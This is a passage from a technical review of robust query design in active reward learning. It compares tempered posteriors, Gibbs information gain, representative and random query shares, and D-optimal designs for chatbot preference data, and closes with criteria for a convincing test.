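Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. With α = 0.5, two answers count as much as one normally would.

The earlier example, in which w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, illustrates the loss. The table gives the robust gain in bits for two speed differences.

| α | Difference of 2.4 | Difference of 5 |
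|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Every query's gain falls towards zero as α does, so a designer who barely trusts the model has little reason to ask anything. In this example, the query with the wider difference remains better at every value of α, so the robust criterion changes the scores but still selects that query.

In other problems it changes the choice a lot. Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated an experimenter who divides 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate how often each succeeds. The true results varied more than the model allowed. The experimenter used the same α for design and updating.

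| α | People given the first version | Typical error of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.106 |
| 0.53 | 33 | 0.091 |
| 0.28 | 18 | 0.075 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.120 |

Moderate distrust reduced the error by a third, but extreme distrust made it larger than it was with no protection. The best design in the table gave nobody the first version, even though the goal was to compare two versions. This can happen because the criterion favors a dependable gain, even from a design that leaves one of the unknowns unmeasured.

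Their other test was a linear regression in which the noise had more extreme values than the model assumed. With random designs, lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the error from 0.68 to 0.46. With optimised designs, it reduced the error only from 0.26 to 0.25. Optimised designs had lower error than random ones at every α, the reverse of what Sloman and colleagues found, but the true relationship in this test was still a straight line, so there was no curve that unrepresentative measurements could miss.

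Tempering alone cannot correct the kind of bias that Box and Draper described. Raising every answer's probability to the same power does not change the best-fitting weights, so the lapsing owner whose every query has a difference of 6 still appears to have w = 0.48. Reaching the same confidence takes 1/α times as many answers, or about 18 times as many when α is 0.056. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too cautious and that nobody yet knows how to adjust α as data come in. They treat α as a subjective choice, like a prior.

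### Replacing the likelihood

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) take a more general route in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*. They replace the probability of an answer with a loss, which scores how badly a given w accounts for it:

P(w | answer) ∝ exp(−ω × loss) × P(w)

The number ω, called the learning rate, sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, the result is the tempered posterior again, with ω in place of α. Other losses can reduce the weight of only those measurements that lie far from what the model predicts.

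Barlas and colleagues choose queries by a matching criterion, the Gibbs expected information gain. Like the ordinary gain, it averages the change in belief over possible answers, but it weights each answer by how well it scores under the loss instead of by its probability under the model. An answer that looks like an error therefore has less influence on which query comes next.

One of the four experiments by Barlas and colleagues is close to preference learning. A simulated person compares two baskets of three goods and marks on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly they prefer one of them. After ten such queries, the learner predicts answers to new comparisons. Barlas and colleagues tested the learner with the correct model, with a 40 percent chance that each answer was distorted, and with noise four or ten times as large as the model assumed. The table gives the average prediction error, with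 ω = 0.6 in the tempered rows.

| Queries chosen by | Updating | Correct model | Distorted answers | More noise than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | Ordinary | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Ordinary gain | Tempered | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Gibbs gain | Tempered | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random | Tempered | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

Tempering did little good while the system kept choosing queries by the ordinary gain. Changing the queries as well reduced the error from distorted answers by about a quarter. But random queries did about as well as the Gibbs gain in all three conditions, with differences no larger than the statistical error. A ten-query session took about 80 minutes with random queries and about 134 with the Gibbs gain, and most of that time was spent updating beliefs. With only ten queries and 50 simulations per condition, the experiment can't rule out a modest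 advantage for either method.

An experiment on drug concentrations in the blood, with five measurements and ω = 0.2, showed more clearly how much accuracy robust methods lose when the model is correct. The ordinary method had a typical error of 1.40, compared with 1.98 for tempering and 2.64 for a loss that discounts outliers. When half the measurements were contaminated, the loss that discounts outliers gave the predictions that best matched the true distribution. Tempering on its own was only slightly better than the ordinary method, and its predictions got worse as data accumulated.

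The most successful losses in these experiments use the slope of the log-probability with respect to the outcome. A choice between two options has no such slope, so tempering is the main method available for ordinary preference queries. There is no agreed way to set ω. Most existing methods need data that the designer doesn't yet have, and Barlas and colleagues used a different value in each experiment. They tested only contaminated data and wrong assumptions about noise, not a wrong formula for the reward, so their results don't show whether the method would have helped with Sloman and colleagues' gambles.

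### Representative queries

A wrong formula is the subject of Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. They divide the squared prediction error into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction that the model could make with ideal data, and f̂ the prediction that the learner has actually reached. Averaged over the cases that matter in use,

E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

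No choice of queries can reduce the first term, which is the 4/45 in the bias formula for the straight-line example. The second term measures how far the data have shifted the learner's fit from the best available one, and includes the (m − 1/3)² in that example. The third term is zero for a linear model but can be positive or negative for other models. When it is negative, the learner's error partly cancels the model's, which Tang and colleagues call de-amplification.

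They also derive an upper limit on the error. This limit grows with the largest ratio of a case's frequency in use to its frequency among the queries. A wrong model does the most damage when the machine often faces kinds of choices it never asked about.

Tang and colleagues turn this into two rules for choosing queries. The first scores each query by

information gain × (1 − λ × D_after/D_before)

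D is the distance between the set of queries and the cases expected in use, measured before and after adding the new query. A query that makes the set more representative of those cases scores higher, and λ sets the weight given to this. The second rule multiplies the score by a factor that favours de-amplification. The learner trains a second model to fit the answers so far, with an objective that also rewards disagreement with the first model, and then prefers queries on which the two disagree.

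When a line was fitted to a quadratic curve, the first rule outperformed both random queries and ordinary information gain, and the second did better still. The second rule also had the lowest error in tests of locating signal sources and choosing times for blood samples. In both of those tests, though, its queries were the least representative of any method, so representativeness may help, but it can't explain why the best rule won.

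The rules require a sample of the cases expected in use, and three settings that there is no principled way to choose. Their protection against a wrong formula also does not extend to bad data. When Barlas and colleagues ran the second rule on a linear regression with outliers, its typical error was 3.16, compared with 2.70 for ordinary information gain and 2.47 for their own method.

### A share of random queries

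The simplest safeguard is to choose most queries for the information they provide and the rest at random from the choices the machine will face in use. Sloman and colleagues recommend including exploratory queries of this kind but do not say how many.

The cost has a simple upper limit. If a share r of the queries is random, the others still provide at least 1 − r of the information that a fully optimised design would, so

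query multiplier ≤ 1/(1 − r)

Making 10 percent of the queries random requires at most 11 percent more queries, and making 20 percent random requires at most 25 percent more. The increase is usually smaller because random queries are informative too. With βw = 1 and differences drawn evenly between 0 and 6 metres per second, a 20 percent share requires 9 percent more queries. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with five weights, where purely random pairs needed roughly 5.4 times as many queries, the same share would require at most 20 percent more.

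In return, the designer can discover mistakes that nobody thought to list. For the owner who likes 2 metres per second best, comparing the slowest movement with the fastest gives no evidence of the curve, however often the robot does it. It would typically take about 32 comparisons between random speeds to reach odds of ten to one for the true curve over a straight line, and somewhat more if the analyst has to estimate the curvature. If 20 percent of queries are random, that means about 160 queries in all. If reward really were a straight line and speed hardly mattered, the same share would require 20 percent more queries.

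Random queries are a slow way to test for a specific problem the designer already suspects. A design with 80 percent of its queries at 2.40 and the rest spread between 0 and 6 needs about 1,150 answers to detect a 10 percent lapse rate at odds of ten to one. The discrimination design in the previous section needs about 170. It makes sense to use targeted queries to test the rival models on the list and random ones to look for problems that aren't on it.

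The analyst can also use the random answers to check the model, by having the system predict each one before learning from it. If the model implies that 85 percent of the predictions should be correct and only 70 percent are, something is wrong with the model. This check needs a fair number of answers. With ten random queries, the proportion of correct predictions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which would reveal only a gross failure. With 50, the standard error is 5 points. A session of 50 queries in which 20 percent are random is therefore too short for the check, but a project that pools thousands of comparisons has enough data.

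Average accuracy can also look fine when the model is badly wrong. The robot whose model treats speed as irrelevant has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its actual accuracy matches. The analyst should also plot the answers to the random queries against the features, or check whether a more flexible model predicts them better. In this example, the plot would show that the speeds of the chosen options cluster around 2 metres per second.

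Random queries reduce bias even if the analyst never uses them to check for it. In the straight-line table, spreading 20 percent of the measurements evenly cut the squared bias by 30 percent and raised the variance by only 4 percent. If a share r of the queries is random, no kind of choice can be more than 1/r times as common in use as among the queries. A 20 percent share therefore caps the ratio in Tang and colleagues' limit at 5. The analyst can then give extra weight to answers about kinds of choice that the system rarely asked about, without giving any answer more than five times its normal weight.

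## Which of these methods active reward learning uses

Researchers in active reward learning use the Fisher information matrix, the basic tool of experimental design, but few of the methods statisticians developed for uncertain response models. Recent papers on choosing queries for language models and image generators assume the logistic model, or its extension to several options, and compare ways of choosing queries under it. None of the papers described below averages its criterion over several response models, maximises the lowest efficiency over them, or chooses queries to find out which model is right. These papers are a small part of a large literature, so others may have tried these methods, but the active learning section of Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey doesn't describe any of them either. That section covers D-optimal design, rules that pick the comparison with the most uncertain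 outcome, and rules that also pick the annotator.

### D-optimal queries for language models

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended D-optimal design from pairs to ranked lists. Each query shows a person a question with several answers to rank. The method assumes the Plackett–Luce response model, which treats a ranking as a series of logistic choices in which the person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two answers, this is the ordinary logistic model.

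Their method represents list i by a matrix Aᵢ, whose columns are the feature differences between every pair of answers in the list. It then finds the shares πᵢ of the budget that maximise

log det(Σ πᵢ Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ)

Standard software can find the best shares, and with d features the design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that these shares also minimise the largest prediction variance across all lists. This guarantee covers the worst case over questions but does not protect against a wrong response model. Papers in this field often describe guarantees of this kind as "worst-case guarantees".

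They tested the method on two datasets of chatbot answers. The first had 2,000 questions with five answers each. They reduced the text to 100 features, fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the recorded rankings, and simulated new rankings from it. After 150 queries, their method ranked the answers as accurately as the next-best method did after 500. On 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, their method needed 300 queries to match what the next-best methods, including random selection, achieved with 1,000.

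That is a reduction of more than two-thirds, but the simulated people followed exactly the model that the learner fitted. The real rankings supplied only the weights. A test like this measures only how well a design works when its model is right. In the one-feature example, the best query for an attentive owner with β = 1 was very inefficient for an owner with β = 2 who sometimes lapses, and simulating only the first owner would never reveal this.

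In a harder test, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts each round with ten replies to each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. They used a selection rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling, then retrained the learner before the next round. Existing reward models judged the replies in place of people. They then checked how well the learned reward ranked 500 new replies to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection did best at every batch size, and it did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

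The reward models that judged the replies are separate networks from the learner, so the true reward need not have the form the learner assumes. The experiment therefore partly tests robustness to a wrong reward formula. It is a poor test of robustness to a wrong response model, because the networks don't produce the errors people make when they get bored, skim a long reply or press the wrong button.

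### Asking only about undecided pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to D-optimality for a reason that has nothing to do with human error. A D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about all the weights, but a reward model mostly has to get the order of the options right. If the learner is already sure that reply A beats reply B, it gains little by measuring how much better A is. Their simpler method gives each pair the score

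score = D(x) − |ŵ·x|

Here ŵ·x is the estimated reward difference and D(x) is half the width of its confidence interval. The score is positive when the interval contains zero. The method always asks about the pair with the highest score.

Zhao and Jun analyze a case with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small reward difference, ε, and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule that evens out the uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² queries to settle every comparison, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With ten comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 queries against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

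They also propose a full experimental design, which minimises the largest ratio of standard error to reward difference over all pairs. For the logistic model, the main term in its query count is within a factor of 1/(8κ) of a theoretical lower bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the pairs. The factor is about 3 if the most certain answer has a probability of 95 percent, and about 19 if that probability is 99.3 percent. The proof assumes that the logistic model is true.

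The main experiment used the recorded human choices in Anthropic's dataset. The learner kept a language model's features fixed, trained only the final layer, and selected pairs for labelling in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, Zhao and Jun's simpler method predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early on and then fell behind. Zhao and Jun say this is because it doesn't use the labels it collects, but their formula for it weights each pair by an estimate of p(1 − p), which depends on the labels. In a second test, each method's learned reward was used to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Judged by two larger reward models, the simpler method's picks were better than those of all five rivals, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

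People don't follow the logistic curve exactly, so these results are better evidence about real use than results from answers simulated with the fitted model. But they don't isolate the effect of the response model, because every method compared fitted the same model.

How much a wrong response model would affect the rule depends on the error. If the person lapses on 10 percent of queries, a tied comparison loses 19 percent of its information, while an easy one with u = 4 loses 77 percent. Lapses therefore do less harm to a rule that chooses nearly tied options than to one that spreads the options widely. If the person instead can't perceive small differences and picks at random when the options seem equal, the tied comparison loses 38 percent of its information and the easy one gains 44 percent, with the threshold δ = 1 used earlier.

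A wrong reward formula is more dangerous. For a single feature, the score is proportional to the difference in speed, so with the owner who likes a middling speed best, the robot would again start by comparing the slowest movement with the fastest. The confidence interval would keep including zero, and the robot would keep repeating that comparison, which can't reveal that the formula is wrong.

### Designs that leave out the choice probabilities

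Some of these designs are less sensitive to a wrong response model than they appear, because they don't use its predictions to choose queries. Mukherjee and colleagues replace the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information with a lower bound that is the same for every query. The bound therefore doesn't affect which queries are chosen, and the design is the same as for a linear model with constant noise.

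*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) makes a similar simplification in a system that learns which style of picture a user likes. The system builds four prompts word by word, shows the user the resulting images at each of six stages, and asks for the best of the four. To choose the prompts in advance, it replaces the probability of each choice with 1/K, where K is the number of options.

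Schacht and colleagues justify this as an average over what the user might want, and note that it is exact for two options if the prior on the weights is Gaussian. This holds for the average choice probability, but not for the average information. Suppose the reward difference is equally likely to be +5 or −5. The average probability of choosing option A is then one half, which gives p(1 − p) = 0.25. But the real value of p(1 − p) is 0.0066 in either case, so the approximation overstates the information about 38 times. It counts the system's uncertainty about the answer as indecision by the user, so it favours options that are too far apart.

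A third example, from robotics and control, is *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025). Its algorithm draws a plausible reward at random, trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximise it, and compares the policy's behaviour with that of the previous policy. An improved version gathers a batch of such pairs and uses experimental design to pick the most informative ones. The method measures the learner's uncertainty with Σ x xᵀ because a program can update it quickly. This matrix again leaves out p(1 − p), so the bound on the total loss during learning grows with the square root of κ′, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If reward differences can reach 5, κ′ is about 150 and the bound is about 12 times as large as it would be with κ′ = 1.

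Ignoring the predicted choices is a crude way to make a design robust, and how much worse it makes the design varies a great deal. With one feature, it always selects the pair with the widest gap, even if that makes the choice easy. The loss was smaller with five features in Liu and colleagues' 2024 simulation. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for pairs, perhaps because they limit the features and weights so that no reward difference exceeds 2, which keeps p(1 − p) between 0.105 and 0.25.

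Schacht and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with answers from outside the fitted model. In their first experiment, the simulated users followed the same model as the learner, with weights taken from a description such as "bright sunshine". In the second, the language model GPT-4.1-mini looked at the four images and chose the one that best matched a given style. Across ten styles, and with strong regularisation, the system trained on designed queries predicted about 60 percent of new choices, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its accuracy barely changed when training was cut from 50 sessions to 10, while accuracy with random queries got worse. This is encouraging because GPT-4.1-mini need not choose according to a logistic formula. However, the study had no human participants, so it did not test whether GPT-4.1-mini errs in the way people do.

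### Richer response models

Other researchers have changed the response model. They usually replace the logistic model with a single alternative, then design queries as though that alternative were certainly true.

The 2013 method of Azari Soufiani and colleagues allows many noise distributions, but the user chooses one before collecting any answers. The method selects whom to ask, based on characteristics such as age, and each person selected ranks all the options. In simulations with normal noise and 100 people, D-optimal selection often did no better than picking people at random, and few differences between the methods were statistically significant. For a second test, Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted their model to 1,000 people's rankings of sushi and treated the fitted weights as the truth, so this test also measured success by the assumed model. It found no significant differences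 between the methods.

They also proposed a criterion that maximises the smallest ratio of reward difference to standard error over all pairs of options. This ratio is the reciprocal of the one in Zhao and Jun's design. In one simulation, the criterion beat random selection at some sample sizes, which suggests that a design for ranking should aim to learn the order of the options rather than the weights. This applies for any noise distribution.

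The "about equal" button that Bıyık and colleagues add is a more practical change because it alters both the answers a person can give and how the system interprets them. A designer who estimates the threshold also doesn't have to choose between Bıyık and colleagues' model and the logistic one.

A larger group of papers gives each annotator a separate β. Liu and colleagues' survey describes several methods, including Barnett and colleagues' 2023 method, that choose which annotator to ask as well as which comparison to show. Many of them assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every topic. But an annotator may be an expert in medicine and not in law, so Liu and colleagues' 2024 method lets β vary by topic. All of these models keep the logistic curve, so they handle uncertainty about how noisy people's answers are, but not about whether the noise has the assumed form.

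*Asking Smarter Questions* models attention in the most detail, with a separate β for each feature. The robot first watches demonstrations and works out which features they taught badly. It then discards what it believed about those features and relearns them from the queries. In simulations of an arm carrying objects across a cluttered surface, this raised the reward of the chosen movements by 13.0 percent over standard selection after five queries, and by 11.3 percent after ten. Those gains come entirely from the changed prior, because the simulated people attended equally to every feature, as in the ordinary logistic model.

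The attention model matters only when the robot also tells the person which features to focus on. It then assumes that the person ignores all the others. In some cases the instruction hurt performance even though the simulated people did ignore the other features. When the demonstrations had left only one feature poorly learned, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest.

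In a user study, twelve people each answered ten queries per task. Both the changed prior and the instruction significantly improved the learned reward. This is evidence that the attention model is useful, but not that it is correct. One participant "liked balancing" the features and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one, so some people probably kept the other features in mind.

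### What reward learning has adopted

The table compares these papers with the robust methods from earlier sections. "Cost or saving" is given in queries where the researchers reported it that way.

| Method | Use for preference queries | Test | Cost or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal design without choice probabilities | Mukherjee and colleagues; Schacht and colleagues; Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Mostly answers simulated from the fitted model; GPT-4.1-mini in one case | 70 percent fewer queries than the closest rival (Mukherjee) |
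| D-optimal design with choice probabilities | Shen and colleagues | Reward models in place of people | Best of eight rules; no single figure |
| Asking about undecided pairs | Zhao and Jun | Recorded human choices | More accurate than five rivals; no query count |
| Other noise distributions | Azari Soufiani and colleagues | Simulated people; sushi rankings | Few significant differences |
| "About equal" button | Bıyık and colleagues | Simulated people | Fewer wrong answers |
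| Separate β for each annotator and topic | Liu and colleagues (2024) | Simulated annotators, with β wrong in some runs | Decisions stayed about as good with β too high |
| Separate β for each feature | *Asking Smarter Questions* | Simulated people; 12 participants | Better reward after ten queries |
| Averaging over response models | Consumer-choice surveys (Rose and colleagues; van Cranenburgh and colleagues) | Simulations; 3,579 survey respondents | 7 percent more queries if the logistic model is true (Rose) |
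| Maximin efficiency over response models | None of the reward-learning papers above; Vayanos and colleagues guard against the worst weights | – | – |
| Discrimination between response models | Choices between gambles (Gonzalez) | Simulated people | No query count |
| Selection that allows for unlisted errors | Barlas and colleagues | Simulated choices between baskets of goods | No clear gain over random queries |

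The methods for handling several response models at once come from research on consumer choice and psychology, where the response model is often the object of study. An economist, for example, may want to know whether travellers minimise regret. Someone training a chatbot wants to learn the reward, and has to account for the response model only to do so.

Reward learning comes closest to testing a wrong response model in studies that check how much harm the wrong model causes but don't change the design. Ghosal and colleagues did this for a wrong value of β, and Sloman and colleagues did it for a wrong theory of choice under risk.

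### Why the methods are hard to transfer

Replacing random pairs with a basic D-optimal design saves many more queries than making that design robust, so it made sense for researchers to adopt the basic design first. Random pairs can need several times as many queries as a D-optimal design, whereas ignoring lapses in the one-feature example barely changed the choice of query when β was right.

Pairwise queries further reduce the benefit of robust design, because there are fewer rival models worth accounting for. Consumer surveys usually offer three or more options, and the choice of model then affects the design much more.

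With large networks, efficiencies also no longer translate into numbers of queries. A language model represents each reply with thousands of features. Liu and colleagues' survey lists 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 8,192 for one with 70 billion. If the learner has 1,000 answers and wants to estimate 4,096 weights, at least 3,096 combinations of weights are unmeasured, and the determinant of the information matrix is zero. Adding a prior makes the determinant positive, but most of the D-error then comes from the prior, and doubling the number of queries no longer halves it. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided the problem by compressing the text to 36 or 100 features.

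The features change whenever the network retrains, so a plan made in the first round may be out of date by the third. Classical designs assume the designer knows the features x and is unsure only about the weights. According to the survey, researchers haven't fully studied how well the usual approximations work with deep networks. Using several response models would make the problem of changing features worse if each one trained its own network, since the models would differ in their features as well as their predicted answers.

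Candidate pools are also enormous. When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between replies to different prompts, 500 prompts gave about 25 million possible pairs, and they drew 20,000 of them at random before applying any selection rule. Finding the best batch of several hundred pairs exactly is out of the question. They use a shortcut, which pretends that the learner has labelled the whole pool and asks how much the criterion would fall if a given pair counted for slightly less. With the logarithm of the determinant as the criterion, that amount is

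v xᵀ I⁻¹ x

Here v is p(1 − p) for the pair and I is the information from the whole pool. The program picks the pairs with the largest values.

This shortcut would extend to several response models that share the same features. Averaging the logarithms of the determinants gives the score Σ πₘ vₘ xᵀ Iₘ⁻¹ x. Apart from a constant, this is the quantity Woods and Lewis use to check an averaged design. Five models would require five of these calculations. Shen and colleagues retrain a small reward network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, so five retrainings per round would still be quick compared with collecting the labels.

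Computing time is therefore a weak reason to leave out lapses or a threshold. It is a better reason to leave out stable differences between people, which accounted for nearly all the computing time in Rose and colleagues' example.

The hardest obstacle may be the data researchers test on. A recorded dataset fixes the query format, so researchers can't add an "about equal" button or a third option afterwards. It also typically holds one answer per pair. Zhao and Jun point out that the randomness in their results comes only from how they split the data, since the recorded label for each pair never changes. Researchers can't use such a dataset to test a discrimination design that repeats the same easy choice 20 times. They also can't separate lapses from differences in taste unless they know which answers came from the same person.

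### What a convincing test would include

Anyone who proposes a robust design for preference queries should show that it helps when the response model is wrong, and how much it costs when the model is right. The papers above each supply part of such a test. Mukherjee and colleagues count the queries needed to reach the same error, but simulate the answers from the fitted model. Zhao and Jun use human answers and include random selection, but report accuracy at given budgets. A convincing test would combine their strengths and add a few more:

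1. **Answers from outside the fitted class.** The simulated people should include some who lapse, some who can't perceive small differences, and some whose reward has a curve or a feature that the learner leaves out. One group should follow the fitted model exactly, to measure the price of protection.
2. **A random baseline.** The random queries should come from the choices that the machine will face in use. An ordinary D-optimal design should be there too. Otherwise a robust design could look good merely because it is a design.
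3. **Queries needed to reach a fixed error.** The tester should set the target before seeing the results, and report how often each method never reaches it.
4. **Separate changes to choosing and fitting.** Each set of queries should go through both the ordinary fitting method and the robust one, as in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments with β.

The third item matters because methods with similar accuracy after a fixed number of queries can differ greatly in how many they need to reach a given accuracy. Learning curves flatten, so if two methods score 70 and 71 percent after 1,000 queries, one may have reached 70 percent hundreds of queries before the other. With a wrong model, the error can also level off above the target, which makes the query multiplier infinite. Averaging only over the runs that reached the target would exclude these failures and make the worst method look better than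 it is.

The error measure should match the reward's intended use. The share of pairs that the learned reward ranks in the wrong order, or the loss from acting on that reward, is a better measure than D-error, which leaves out bias.

Tests need human answers at some stage, because no set of simulated people is sure to include ones who answer as real people do. But measuring accuracy precisely takes many human answers. If a reward model predicts 70 percent of human choices, its measured accuracy on 2,000 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about one percentage point. Testing two methods on the same held-out pairs makes the comparison more precise, because some of the noise cancels. A dataset with several judgements per pair would help more, because the tester could draw a fresh answer in every run.

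Researchers should therefore use simulation to measure small effects, because no user study with a dozen participants could detect the 7 percent increase in queries that averaging caused in Rose and colleagues' example. They should use human studies to look for large effects, since a study with a few dozen people might detect a design that needs three times as many queries. Losses of that size are the reason to consider a robust design.
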